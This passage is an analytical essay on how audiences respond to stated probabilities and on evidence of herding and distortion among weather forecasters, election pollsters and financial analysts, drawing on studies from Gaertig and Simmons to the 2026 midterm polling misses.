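Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated two things that earlier experiments had often mixed together: how sure the adviser sounds, and whether the advice itself allows for more than one outcome. They ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, many of whom were predicting basketball or baseball games due to be played that day. The advice was always good, because it came from betting markets, but the wording varied:

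- Participants rated "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" above a flat statement that the Cubs would win.
- They rated "I am 57% confident" about the same as the flat statement.
- They rated "will probably win" below it.
- They marked advisers down for beginning with "I am not sure, but", whatever advice followed.

The blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), which quotes the paper at length, reports how participants chose between two advisers. When the first adviser gave a flat prediction and the second gave an approximate percentage, 82.4% chose the second. When the advisers swapped styles, 16.2% did. Participants were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice.

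People also tend to respond well to forecasts that include a range. In 12 studies by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), 17,615 people made a prediction and then saw someone else's. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game, while others also saw that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people were more likely to prefer the other forecast to their own when it came with a range, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

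These results are compatible with the confidence heuristic. Gaertig and Simmons compared a probability with a claim of certainty about a ball game, and any fan knows that such certainty is absurd. Price and Stone's students compared two sets of probabilities. A person can reject "the Cubs will win" and still be more impressed by 90% than by an honest 70%. In one of the 2018 studies, the preference for uncertain advice was stronger when the stated probability was higher. The experiments show that a forecaster doesn't need to claim certainty, but she may still gain by exaggerating her probabilities.

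The subject of the forecast probably matters as well. In the study by Sah and colleagues, advisers estimated a stranger's weight, and participants were told that the advisers had seen a full-body picture, so an adviser who was only 30% sure looked badly informed. The result of a game that hasn't started can't be looked up, so low confidence about it need not look like ignorance. Rude (2023) suggested in a talk that this difference in perceived uncertainty could reconcile the two sets of findings.

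Recent experiments support this and suggest that audiences also differ. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who did badly took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation suggested that certainty was reasonable. Advisers who made several predictions also looked more expert when their confidence varied between them (for example, 55%, 90% and 20%), even if it was lower on average. Such variation makes a forecaster appear to know which questions are hard.

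### Contradicting what people expect or want

The advice in the sports experiments was rarely unwelcome. Contradicting what an audience expects and contradicting what it wants seem to have different effects.

Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, isolated the effect of contradicting expectations. Their 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar in which six or seven of the ten balls were green. A computerised adviser was equally likely to be perfect or defective, and a defective one was right half the time. With seven green balls, a participant who hears "blue" should lower the probability that the adviser is perfect from 50% to 38%, and shouldn't pay for its advice again. Forecasters gain by confirming what everyone already thinks only if their audience reasons this way.

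Contrary to this reasoning, the participants bought the adviser's next piece of advice as often after "blue" as after "green", and about half of them didn't change their opinion of its quality. They still used the advice when guessing the colour. This is somewhat encouraging for forecasters who state surprising probabilities, but the participants judged the adviser before learning whether it was right, and people rarely have strong feelings about the colour of a ball.

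People do care about their own investment strategies. Bregolin and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Schoar and Sun (2024) in which participants rated financial advice significantly higher when it agreed with their existing beliefs about active and passive investing. The two experiments differed in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that a forecaster should worry more about contradicting something her audience is attached to than about surprising them.

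### Judging the forecast by the result

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people judge decisions partly by their outcomes even with nothing at stake, so resentment may not be the only reason the adviser in Collins and Mandel's experiment lost credibility when the stock went the wrong way. For *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), they asked students to judge other people's medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students thought better of the decision when the patient lived than when he died, although they knew the odds and the doctor could not have known the result. When asked, students said that outcomes should not affect such judgments.

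Forecasts are especially vulnerable to outcome bias because many people read any probability above 50% as a prediction that the event will happen and any probability below 50% as a prediction that it won't. Someone who judges forecasts this way gives the same credit for 51% as for 99%. If a forecaster believes the probability is 49%, reporting 51% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0004 but reverses this audience's verdict. Reporting 5% when she believes 30% doesn't change the verdict, so the audience gives her no reason to resist other pressures to lower her number.

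### Election probabilities

Election forecasts add another source of confusion, because a vote share and a probability of winning are both percentages. If a model expects a candidate to get 52% of a two-party vote, with a standard error of two points, her chance of winning is about 84%. A reader who mistakes the 84% for a vote share will expect a landslide.

In a survey experiment for *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes showed people the same hypothetical race as either a projected vote share or a probability of winning. Seeing the probability made people more certain that the leading candidate would win, and many respondents confused the two figures. In a second experiment, a game in which voting cost money, people became less likely to vote as the stated probability moved away from 50%. A game can't show how many people stay home in a real election,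 but it gives election forecasters a reason to worry about turnout as well as accuracy. If supporters of the leading candidate think a 90% forecast will keep people from voting, they may blame the forecaster for publishing it.

Charts can also encourage false certainty. John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, told CJR's *Hanging off the Line* (2024) that when a chart has a central line, people focus mainly on it. His paper's 2024 poll tracker showed a range of likely values around each candidate's line. He would have preferred to show only the ranges unless readers asked for the lines, but thought it would be hard to persuade a newsroom to do that.

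The complaint that forecasters "gave up" in 2024 by calling the presidential race 50–50 shows how an even forecast can annoy people whoever wins. Ben Recht and Leif Weatherby also complained that the race was supposed to be "razor thin", yet Donald Trump won every swing state. That complaint confuses uncertainty about who will win with a prediction that the margin will be small. On 30 October, Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight had written that if the polls were as wrong as in 2020, Trump would win all seven swing states and 312 electoral votes. A four-point error the other way would give all seven states to Kamala Harris. Trump won 312 electoral votes, but he led the popular vote by less than two points, so the race was also close.

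A 50–50 forecast gave readers reason to prepare for either result, though the critics were right that it didn't identify a winner. A forecaster who had moved to 65% to seem more useful would have been inventing information. Participants in the 2018 sports experiments preferred higher stated probabilities, which suggests that forecasters get little credit for honesty when they give even odds.

Gelman, Hullman and colleagues argue in their 2020 election paper that forecasters have incentives to be both overconfident and underconfident. A confident forecast gets attention and makes a model look informative, while a cautious one protects its author from embarrassment. Suppose a modeller believes that the favourite has a 90% chance and publishes 75%. If the favourite wins, readers who check only whether the modeller picked the winner will say she was right. If the favourite loses, she can point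 out that she gave the other candidate a one in four chance. Her caution worsens her expected Brier score by about 0.02, a difference too small to detect from one election. Caution is less attractive if a rival is publishing 95% and getting the media attention.

### Rain forecasts and unequal blame

Weather forecasters make enough predictions for researchers to measure their bias directly. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 of the company's forecasts for 42 American locations with what happened. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

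The usual explanation is that people blame forecasters more for unexpected rain than for unexpected sunshine. Nate Silver writes in *The weatherman is not a moron* (2012) that nobody minds when a forecast of rain turns into a nice day, but if it rains unexpectedly, people "curse the weatherman for ruining their picnic." A missed storm can destroy property or kill people, while a false alarm usually leads only to some unneeded preparation.

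Unequal blame alone doesn't fit the numbers very well, however. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is her squared error, multiplied by some factor whenever it rains. She minimizes her expected penalty by multiplying the honest odds of rain by the same factor. Turning 5.5% into 20% takes a factor of about 4.3. If the company had applied that factor to every forecast, it would have rained only about 35% of the time when the forecast was 70%, but the 70% forecasts were well calibrated. Something must have inflated the low probabilities in particular.

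Gizmodo's *Why do we force weather forecasters to lie to us* suggests that nobody pays attention to a 10% chance, so forecasters raise it to 20%. Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with a Weather Channel meteorologist, suggest another cause. The human forecasters edited descriptions such as "partly cloudy" rather than the probabilities, and software adjusted the probabilities to match. The software seemed to treat every probability below 30% as "dry" and therefore nearly equivalent. The overstatement is well documented, but fear of blame may not explain all of it.

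Electronic Design's *Weather forecasting bests economic, seismic predictions* quotes Silver as saying that the Weather Channel avoided exactly 50% because it might seem "wishy-washy", but this claim calls for the same caution. In Bickel and Kim's data, the channel's forecasts for eight days ahead gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. However, humans rarely edited forecasts that far ahead. In the same-day forecasts, which they did edit, 50% was more common than 60%.

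The bias also seems to have shrunk. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. The Weather Channel's forecasts for the next day overstated the chance of rain by an average of 3.2 percentage points in the cooler months and 0.6 in the warmer ones. The National Weather Service's forecasts understated it by 1.7 and 3.0 points respectively, partly because the service usually left 10% forecasts off its website and the researchers counted the missing forecasts as zero. These averages could still hide inflated forecasts when the chance of rain was low.

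Inflating a probability is a poor way to protect people from a costly surprise. Suppose a couple can move their wedding indoors for $500, and rain would do $5,000 of damage if they stayed outdoors. Moving is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 10%. An honest forecast of 5.5% would keep them outdoors, while an inflated forecast of 20% would lead them to spend $500 to avoid an expected loss of $275. If rain would do $50,000 of damage, moving would be worthwhile at any chance above 1%, so the honest forecast would be enough to justify it.

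A forecaster has a reason to overstate the probability of an unpopular outcome if people will blame her for failing to warn them, and to understate it if they will blame her for causing alarm or damaging confidence.

### Media prominence and accuracy

Journalists choose which forecasts most people hear about, and their choices don't seem to favour accuracy. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The experts the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues.

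Tetlock suggests that journalists look for people who tell simple, confident stories, and that experts who want attention learn to supply them. His data can't separate these explanations. The finding is also a tendency across a group, so it doesn't show that any particular famous forecaster is inaccurate, and it predates the websites that made a few forecasters famous for publishing probabilities. Tetlock promised his experts anonymity, so the overconfidence he measured was probably not just a public performance, and those who appeared on television most may have believed what they said.

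### A checklist for a particular audience

A forecaster can use these questions to predict how people will react to the probability she states, and a reader can use them to guess how she might have adjusted it to get a better reaction.

- Can the audience easily see how her earlier forecasts turned out? If not, expect it to reward confidence. If so, expect it to punish failed certainty much more than excessive caution.
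- Is it choosing between her and other forecasters? Competition makes exaggeration more tempting.
- Does it think that an expert should know the answer? People are likely to accept 60% about next week's game more readily than 60% about a fact.
- Is the outcome merely surprising, or does it threaten something the audience wants or believes? Expect more hostility if it is a threat.
- Would people be angrier about a missed warning or a false alarm? The first encourages her to overstate the probability and the second to understate it.
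- Is her number close to 50%? Small changes around that point can decide whether people later call her right or wrong.
- Will a journalist or manager pass the forecast on? If so, the range and the explanation may not survive.

Suppose an economist tells a conference of shop owners that there is a 30% chance of a recession next year. They can't easily check her record, they don't want a recession, and the next speaker is sure there won't be one. She should expect them to prefer the next speaker. Beginning with "I'm not sure, but" will strengthen that preference without making her forecast more honest. She would do better to state the 30% plainly, explain its basis, and say which precautions are worth taking at that probability. Some of them will still say she was wrong if there is no recession, and if there is one, those who ordered too much stock may complain that she told them it wouldn't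 happen.

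## Testing election polls for herding

Election polls are among the few forecasts for which statisticians can estimate how much honest forecasters should disagree. Two pollsters who ask the same question in the same week will reach different people, so their results should differ by chance. If published polls agree more closely than random sampling would produce, herding is one possible explanation. Pollsters have the motive Keynes described, since a miss does less harm to a firm's reputation when other firms miss too.

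Herding can make an average of polls less accurate than it appears. With ten independent polls of 800 people each, the average lead has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 1.1 points. If eight of the ten pollsters copy the first two, the standard error rises to 2.5 points, even though the polls look more consistent.

### Counting the missing outliers

Suppose a race is exactly tied and a pollster interviews 800 voters at random. The standard error of each candidate's share is about 1.8 points. Nearly every vote that one candidate gains is a vote the other loses, so the standard error of the lead is twice as large, about 3.5 points. About 52% of such polls should show a lead of 2.5 points or less, whichever candidate is ahead. If one candidate is really 3 points ahead, only about 38% should show a lead that small.

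Just before the 2024 presidential election, Nate Silver applied this test to 249 polls of the seven swing states. He found that 193 of them, or 78%, had the candidates within 2.5 points of each other, according to emptywheel's *Male Pollsters Shocked — Shocked!! — When a Woman Pollster Discovers Women Voters*, a blog post that quotes his analysis. Given their sample sizes, only about 55% should have been that close, even if every state was tied. *PollWatch 2024, Part XIV* (2024) reports that Silver put the odds of so much agreement at 1 in 9.5 trillion. In Wisconsin, 92% of the polls were that close, and he put the odds at 1 in 2.8 million.

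Silver concluded that pollsters were herding. Josh Clinton and John Lapinski, quoted in Political Wire's *There should be a broader range of poll results* (2024), thought this was possible, but said the results might also have bunched together because pollsters adjusted their data in similar ways, even if none of them looked at anyone else's results.

### How weighting shrinks the spread

The economist Justin Wolfers quantified a similar objection. Silver's calculation treats polls as simple random samples, but pollsters weight their data, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the electorate. Many now weight by recalled vote, or how respondents say they voted last time. If a sample contains too few people who voted for Trump in 2020, the pollster gives each of them more weight until the sample matches the 2020 result.

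Weighting by past vote removes most of a poll's random error, which comes mainly from sampling too many of one party's regular supporters. The rest comes from chance variation in how many people who have changed their minds end up in the sample. Suppose that half the electorate voted for each party last time and that 5% of each party's voters have since switched to the other. For a poll of 800 people, weighting reduces the standard error of the lead from 3.5 points to about 1.5, so about 90% of polls should fall within 2.5 points of a tie.

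Wolfers assumed that a third of polls had a 58% chance of coming that close and that the other two thirds, because of weighting, had a 90% chance. That gives 79% overall, almost exactly what Silver found, so on these assumptions herding isn't needed to explain his result.

The 90% is fairly optimistic, however. The table shows how it changes for a poll of 800 people in a tied race.

| Assumption | Standard error of the lead | Polls within 2.5 points of a tie |
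|---|---|---|
| No weighting by past vote | 3.5 points | 52% |
| Weighting; 5% of each side has switched | 1.5 points | 90% |
| Weighting; 10% of each side has switched | 2.1 points | 76% |
| Weighting; 5% has switched and a fifth of voters sat out the last election | 2.1 points | 77% |

People who didn't vote last time weaken the method because they have no past vote to weight by. If the weighted polls had a 77% chance of showing a close race instead of 90%, the expected total would be about 71%, and Silver's 78% would be roughly a 1 in 100 event, which is suspicious but far more likely than 1 in 9.5 trillion. The odds depend almost entirely on how firms adjusted their raw data, which nobody can learn by counting published results.

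### Britain's dead heat in 2015

In their final polls before Britain's 2015 general election, all nine members of the British Polling Council had the Conservatives and Labour either level or one point apart. The Conservatives won by 6.6 points. The industry commissioned an independent inquiry, whose investigators had the raw data. In *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls*, Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016) concluded that the main cause of the error was unrepresentative samples, which contained too many Labour supporters and too few Conservatives. This does not explain why the polls agreed so closely.

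An earlier analysis by Matt Singh compared the polls with simple random samples and found no evidence of herding. Sturgis and colleagues thought that was the wrong comparison, for much the same reason as Wolfers. They tested whether the polls' disagreement about the lead shrank during the campaign by more than the firms' growing sample sizes could explain. It did, and the variance, a measure of spread, fell by half. But the trend wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27), meaning that if nothing had really changed, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time. With so few polls, the test could easily have missed real herding.

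The inquiry then looked at why the polls had converged. Five of the firms had changed their methods during the campaign, but these changes explain little of the convergence. When the investigators applied those firms' earlier methods to the final polls, the spread grew by less than 10%. It would have had to double to match the spread at the start of the campaign.

A second calculation found a much larger effect. When the investigators reweighted every firm's final poll in the same way, by sex, age, region and 2010 vote, the results ranged from a four-point Labour lead to a two-point Conservative lead. The firms' own choices of method had made their results more alike. This looks like herding, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The firms had made most of these choices before the campaign began, so the choices can't explain why polls converged during it. A firm may also have chosen its weights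 because they suited its way of finding respondents, in which case they would have removed real error.

The firms' estimates of the lead converged, but their estimates of each party's share didn't. Sturgis and colleagues explain how herding could produce this pattern. Newspapers report the lead, so a pollster might hesitate over an adjustment that produced an unusual lead, but wouldn't care whether the parties were tied at 33% or 35%.

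They also distinguish between drifting towards other firms' results and drifting towards a tie. Firms that copy an average that is already wrong spread the error but don't create it. Drifting towards a tie could produce both the agreement and the error, and it appeals to pollsters because nobody can accuse them of naming the wrong winner. The inquiry concluded that herding may have contributed to the consensus. It thought deliberate collusion unlikely and suggested that each firm was probably trying to make its estimate as accurate as it could.

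### The poll that Survation withheld

The day after the election, Survation's chief executive, Damian Lyons Lowe, revealed that his firm had withheld a telephone poll of 1,045 people carried out on 6 May, the day before the vote. The poll, which appears in the inquiry's list of final polls, put the Conservatives on 37% and Labour on 31%, and the actual result was 37.8% and 31.2%. Lyons Lowe wrote that he had "chickened out" of publishing it because it was so far from all the other polls, including his own firm's.

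Lyons Lowe had good reason to doubt the result, and a sensible adjusted estimate would have been much closer to a tie than to a six-point lead. But readers expect a poll to report the firm's own findings. If Survation had published the poll with a warning that it was probably an outlier, readers could have decided how much weight to give it.

The case proves that at least one pollster has suppressed an outlier out of fear, but not how often this happens. Survation's poll turned out to be right, so admitting that it had withheld the poll brought the firm some credit as well as embarrassment. A firm that had withheld a poll wrongly showing Labour six points ahead would have had no such reason to admit it.

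SurveyMonkey published an outlier, and it was the only company whose poll in the final week had the correct lead. Sturgis and colleagues point out that the poll understated the Conservatives by four points and Labour by three, so the errors largely cancelled out. Publishing an outlier that turns out to be right takes some courage, but it doesn't necessarily mean the pollster used a better method.

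Australian pollsters had a similar failure in 2019. Their final national polls gave Labor between 51% and 52% of the vote after preferences, but the governing Coalition won with about 51.5%. The polls had also agreed closely throughout the campaign. Brian Schmidt, a Nobel prize-winning astronomer, calculated that the odds against so little variation were more than 100,000 to 1. Like Silver, he assumed random sampling. An industry inquiry later blamed unrepresentative samples that weighting had failed to correct, and couldn't determine whether firms had also herded.

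### Comparing each poll with earlier and later ones

Pasek, Mercer and colleagues' *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, the report of an AAPOR task force, confirms that the American polls were unusually close together. In swing states with at least five presidential polls in the final two weeks, the typical spread (standard deviation) of the leads within a state was 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016.

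The task force then used a test that doesn't require knowing how much honest polls should vary. Pollsters can copy only results that already exist, so if firms herd, their polls should be closer to the previous week's polls than to the following week's. The task force measured how far each poll was from the average of other firms' polls in the seven days before its release and in the seven days after. Overall, it found no significant difference. One firm's polls were significantly closer to the earlier ones, but that isn't strong evidence that the firm herded, because testing twenty honest firms at the usual 5% level would produce one false alarm on average.

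This test works badly when the consensus doesn't move. Suppose the average is a tie both before and after a poll comes out. A firm finds Kamala Harris four points ahead but publishes a one-point lead to avoid attention. Its poll is one point from both the earlier and later averages, so the test doesn't detect the adjustment. Pasek and colleagues note that the 2024 polls moved only slightly, despite Joe Biden's withdrawal and attempts to assassinate Trump. If the consensus was steady, the test would also miss firms that drifted towards a tie without consulting other polls and firms that withheld outliers.

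The task force's strongest evidence against herding came from raw data that pollsters shared. Its members reweighted 59 samples themselves, using the same demographic categories for each and, where possible, respondents' 2020 vote. Among samples that recorded the 2020 vote, the spread of the errors was 7.5 points before weighting, 5.2 after demographic weighting and about 4.1 after adding past vote. The firms' own weights produced a spread of 4.8. These figures are larger than 2.3 because the samples came from many different contests.

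Applying a common method to the firms' data had increased the spread among British polls, but it left the American polls about as close together as the firms' published results. If firms had been choosing weights to get a conventional answer, applying one fixed method should have produced more disagreement than they published. Pasek and colleagues therefore attribute most of the agreement to shared methods. Their evidence comes only from firms that volunteered their data, and a firm that had herded would have been less likely to volunteer.

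The polls also disagreed widely about particular groups. Some showed Harris winning Hispanic voters by 25 points, while others showed her behind. Shared weighting could cause this, because weighting by past vote controls the overall balance between the parties but lets the results for each group vary. However, a pollster who adjusted only the headline number would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't help decide between the explanations.

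### Polls with nothing to copy

Another approach is to compare pollsters who had other results to copy with pollsters who didn't. *Robo-Polls* (Clinton and Rogers, 2013) studied 159 polls from the 2012 Republican presidential primaries. More than two thirds used automated calls with recorded questions. The rest used human interviewers and were more expensive and better regarded.

Automated and human polls were about equally accurate overall. But when no human poll had come out in a state, the automated polls were significantly less accurate, even after Clinton and Rogers controlled for other differences. Automated pollsters may have used the human polls as a guide, and they had reason to do so. The paper argues, in a passage quoted by Political Wire (2012), that pollsters know people will compare their results with earlier ones, and that they get more attention if their results fit the story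 the press is telling.

Herding may have made individual polls more accurate. A pollster with a poor sample can reduce her error by copying a pollster with a good one, and anyone who grades firms on the error in their final polls will reward her for it. But her poll then adds little new evidence to a polling average.

The result has other possible explanations. States that human pollsters surveyed late or not at all may have been harder to poll for reasons the controls didn't capture. According to Political Wire's *Study Casts Light on Robo-Polls* (2013), Clinton and Rogers also acknowledged that they hadn't tested whether human pollsters took cues from automated polls. Copying is especially tempting in primaries, where voters can't fall back on party loyalty and often change their minds late, so a pollster has little past data to check her results against.

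### When everyone chooses the same cautious method

All these tests are designed to detect firms responding to one another's results, but firms could also respond separately to the same past error. Suppose one reasonable method shows the Democrats ahead by 13 points and another shows them ahead by 9, and pollsters embarrassed themselves at the last election by overstating the Democrats. If every firm chooses the second method because it is less likely to repeat the embarrassment, the polls will cluster around 9. Comparing them with earlier and later polls will show no sign of copying, because no firm copied another. An investigator who reweights the data with the same popular method will also get 9 and correctly report that shared methods explain the agreement, but neither test will show why the firms chose that method.

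Pasek and colleagues warned that similar methods can amplify "shared blind spots", particularly if most firms make the same assumptions about who will vote. American pollsters had overstated support for the Democrats in three consecutive presidential elections, and many had changed their methods in response. According to a Pew analysis cited in Rothschild (2026), *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted by party or past vote.

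In the 2026 midterms, the polls instead underestimated the Democrats. Rothschild reports that the final Silver Bulletin average put them 8.9 points ahead in the national vote for the House of Representatives, and that early counts had them winning by about 13. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026), Elliott Morris puts the margin at about 14. He found that Democrats beat their polls by an average of 3.5 points across the House vote and individual races. The typical miss in either direction since 1998 was 2.8 points, so the 2026 error was larger than usual but not extraordinary.

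Some individual misses were much larger. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, compared final polling averages with early vote counts. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas led by 2.3 points in the polls but trailed by 7.1 in the early count. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia led by 8.6 points in the polls and by 18 in the early count.

A few pollsters came much closer. AtlasIntel's final national poll had the Democrats ahead by 14.1 points. It also had Roy Cooper leading by 15 points in North Carolina's Senate race, which he won by 19.5. The journalist Eric Michael Garcia had publicly predicted that polls would understate the Democrats, but he admits in *The tortured pollsters department* (2026) that he disregarded that poll because of the firm's uneven record.

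### Recalled votes or turnout

One explanation for the 2026 miss is that weighting by recalled vote gave Trump's supporters too much influence. *Total Recall Bias*, by Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting, made this argument before the election. They found that some 2024 Trump voters who had since soured on him no longer said they had voted for him. Many said they hadn't voted or had chosen a minor party.

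Suppose a perfectly representative poll reaches 100 people, of whom 50 voted for Harris and 50 for Trump. Two of the Trump voters now support the Democrats and say they didn't vote in 2024. Everyone else still supports the same party, so the Democrats should lead by 52 to 48. But the pollster sees 50 Harris voters and only 48 Trump voters. She knows the groups should be equal, so she weights each to 49. This cuts the Democrats' lead from four points to two, because she makes up for the disillusioned Trump voters by counting loyal ones more heavily. Nuttycombe and colleagues estimated that this effect would cause a standard national poll to understate the Democrats by one or two points.

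Elliott Morris attributes most of the miss to turnout instead. Pollsters use likely-voter models to predict which respondents will vote, often based partly on whether they voted in the past. He argues that pollsters reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote. His firm's poll weighted all adults to match the 2024 result, but respondents who said they would definitely vote had backed Harris by 5.2 points. A survey of people who voted in 2026 found that they had backed her by about 5 points. The definite voters in his September and October polls favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the final result.

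A poll in Maine shows how much these models can matter. Garcia reports that Marist had the Democrat Hannah Pingree leading the governor's race by 11 points among all registered voters, but tied among those it considered likely to vote. She won by more than 17 points. Garcia picked this poll as the worst he had seen, so it isn't typical.

Morris's comparison of past votes doesn't rule out the recall problem. Both surveys relied on what people said about their 2024 vote, so they would still match if former Trump voters misreported it equally in both. His better evidence is the Democrats' 15.2-point lead among his definite voters, which was slightly too large. If weighting by recalled vote had seriously understated the Democrats, that lead should have been too small. But he identified definite voters as the best guide after seeing the result, and his firm's final published poll had the Democrats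 ahead by 12. He also has some stake in the answer, since his poll weights by past vote, a practice Morris and Nir (2026) defend in *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*.

The two explanations overlap. Weighting all adults to the last result assumes only that people report their past votes accurately. Weighting likely voters to it also assumes that both sides' supporters will turn out at the same rate, which is a poor assumption for a midterm with an unpopular president in office.

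Nuttycombe and colleagues give an example from Virginia's 2025 election for governor. Pollsters' samples matched the state's 2024 presidential result on average, but an exit poll suggested that the people who voted in 2025 had backed Harris by 11.7 points, roughly six points more than the state as a whole. They estimate that misreported votes accounted for only half a point of the 11.7, so nearly all of the difference came from who turned out. Together with Morris's data, this makes turnout the better explanation for most of the 2026 miss, though misreported votes may have added a point or two.

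Polls can underestimate either party's support by assuming that the electorate will resemble the previous one. Pasek and colleagues found that most surveys in 2024 assumed an electorate distributed much like that of 2020, and so missed a surge in turnout in places that favoured Trump. A pollster who responded by modelling the 2026 electorate on that of 2024 would have corrected for that surge but made the same assumption again.

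### Whether pollsters were afraid

Several people suspected before the 2026 vote that pollsters were overreacting. In October, the analyst Sean Trende suggested that they might be "overly sensitive about misses in 2016, 2020, and 2024", according to Political Wire's *What Might a Polling Miss Look Like?* (2026). He also raised the possibility that they were relying too heavily on turnout patterns from 2024. Garcia argues that pollsters feared another miss, and that Trump's lawsuit against the Iowa pollster Ann Selzer over her final 2024 poll made them more cautious.

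Nobody has shown that fear of embarrassment caused the 2026 miss. The polls erred in the direction that frightened pollsters would have chosen, but honest pollsters who overcorrected after recent elections would have erred the same way. Three misses in the same direction are evidence that a method needs correcting. A pollster may end up with the same weights and the same estimate whether she makes that correction to improve her accuracy or to protect her job.

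There was some reason to think the correction was too large. Pasek and colleagues found that polls in recent midterms had only small errors, overstating the Republicans by 0.6 points in 2022 and the Democrats by 0.1 points in 2018. The repeated large misses had all come in years when Trump was on the ballot, and he wasn't on it in 2026. Pollsters who carried over a correction designed for those years were probably making a mistake, but that doesn't show they acted out of fear.

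Firms' internal records of what they considered and rejected would be better evidence. They would show whether a firm had tried several turnout models and repeatedly published results from the one least likely to embarrass it. Registering methods in advance would make such choices easier to detect. Lyons Lowe's admission in 2015 was evidence of this kind because he revealed both the number he withheld and why. No pollster is known to have made a similar admission about 2026.

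## Testing financial analysts and economists for herding

The penalties for unusual forecasts are easier to study among financial analysts than among pollsters, because outsiders rarely learn how much an outlier poll hurt the firm that published it. Sell-side analysts, who work for brokerage firms and investment banks, publish forecasts of companies' earnings for investors to use. The I/B/E/S database stores these forecasts with a code for each analyst and employer, so researchers can see how far an analyst's forecasts were from those of other analysts, how accurate they were, and whether she later moved to a better firm, moved to a worse one, or left the database.

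### Whether bold analysts lose their jobs

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, used these records to test the theory that employers think less of people who disagree with their peers. They treated an analyst who stopped appearing in the database as having lost her job.

They defined a bold forecast as one that deviates from the consensus. For each company, they ranked analysts by how far their forecasts were from the average of the others' and converted the ranks into scores from 0 to 100. If nine analysts cover a company, the furthest from the others scores 100, the third furthest scores 75 and the closest scores 0. An analyst's boldness is her average score across the companies she follows. Ranking prevents an analyst from looking bold merely because she covers companies whose earnings are hard to predict. They measured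 accuracy with a similar ranking by size of error.

Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. This was also true after bold forecasts, even when accuracy was the same. Inexperienced analysts seem to have responded to these incentives, since they stayed closer to the consensus than experienced analysts did. They also published later, when they could see more of the other analysts' forecasts.

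This is the most direct evidence of a reputational penalty for standing apart, but the accuracy ranking ignores the size of errors, so another explanation is possible. Suppose two analysts each come last for half their companies and first for the other half. When they come last, one misses by 5 cents a share and the other by 50. They have the same accuracy score, but the one with the larger misses will usually look bolder, because an analyst who misses by much more than her colleagues must have made a forecast far from theirs. An employer who punishes large errors would therefore appear to punish boldness.

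In a master's dissertation, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?*, Marcelino (2015) applied much the same method to American analysts from 1983 to 2013. On average, 10.6% of them left the database each year. The table shows how much higher or lower this rate was for the boldest analysts, after controlling for accuracy.

| Boldest analysts | Change in the chance of leaving |
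|---|---|
| Top 5%, all analysts | +1.1 points (could be chance) |
| Top 5%, with three years' experience | +3.2 points |
| Top 5%, with more than three years' experience | +2.0 points |
| Top 10%, before 2003 | +4.7 points |
| Top 10%, from 2003 | −0.4 points |

The evidence on experience is weak. The estimate for inexperienced analysts barely passes a lenient test of statistical significance, and the figure for all analysts does not fall between the figures for the two groups it combines, as it normally would. The change over time is much clearer. Before 2003, being among the boldest tenth raised an analyst's chance of leaving by almost half. From 2003 it made practically no difference, and bold analysts became more likely than before to move to a larger firm.

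### When leaving is a promotion

Employers may have stopped punishing boldness, or leaving the database may no longer be a sign of punishment. Hong and colleagues had thought it unlikely that many analysts left for better jobs. Cen, Ornthanalai and Schiller (2017), in *Navigating Wall Street*, used LinkedIn and similar sites to trace 1,825 people who left between 2007 and 2013. Of these, 587 (32%) had gone straight to the buy side, meaning hedge funds, pension funds and other institutions that invest money, where many sell-side analysts want to work.

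Analysts who moved to the buy side tended to have made bolder forecasts than those who stayed in their jobs. Researchers who count every departure as a dismissal would therefore mistake some of these moves for penalties for boldness.

The 32% figure is probably too high for all leavers. Cen and colleagues searched for 3,239 people and found 56%, and people with impressive new jobs are more likely to advertise them online. If none of the missing people went to the buy side, the share would be 18%. They also describe departures as voluntary unless the analyst's firm had closed, so their "voluntary" leavers must include people who were forced out.

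Their results still support the original finding on accuracy. The least accurate 5% of analysts were 3.6 percentage points more likely than others to leave the database, close to the 3.8 points that Hong and colleagues found. When Cen and colleagues excluded people who moved to the buy side, the link between poor accuracy and leaving became stronger and more regular.

In the early 2000s, American regulators stopped investment banks from using banking revenue to pay for research. *Regulations and Brain Drain* (2019) found that star analysts at these banks then became more likely to leave the profession or join the buy side. A summary published by the Cato Institute puts the share leaving at 5.1% before the rules and 11.8% afterwards. Marcelino's results for the two periods may therefore differ partly because a departure became a weaker sign that an analyst had been penalized.

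### Paying for optimism

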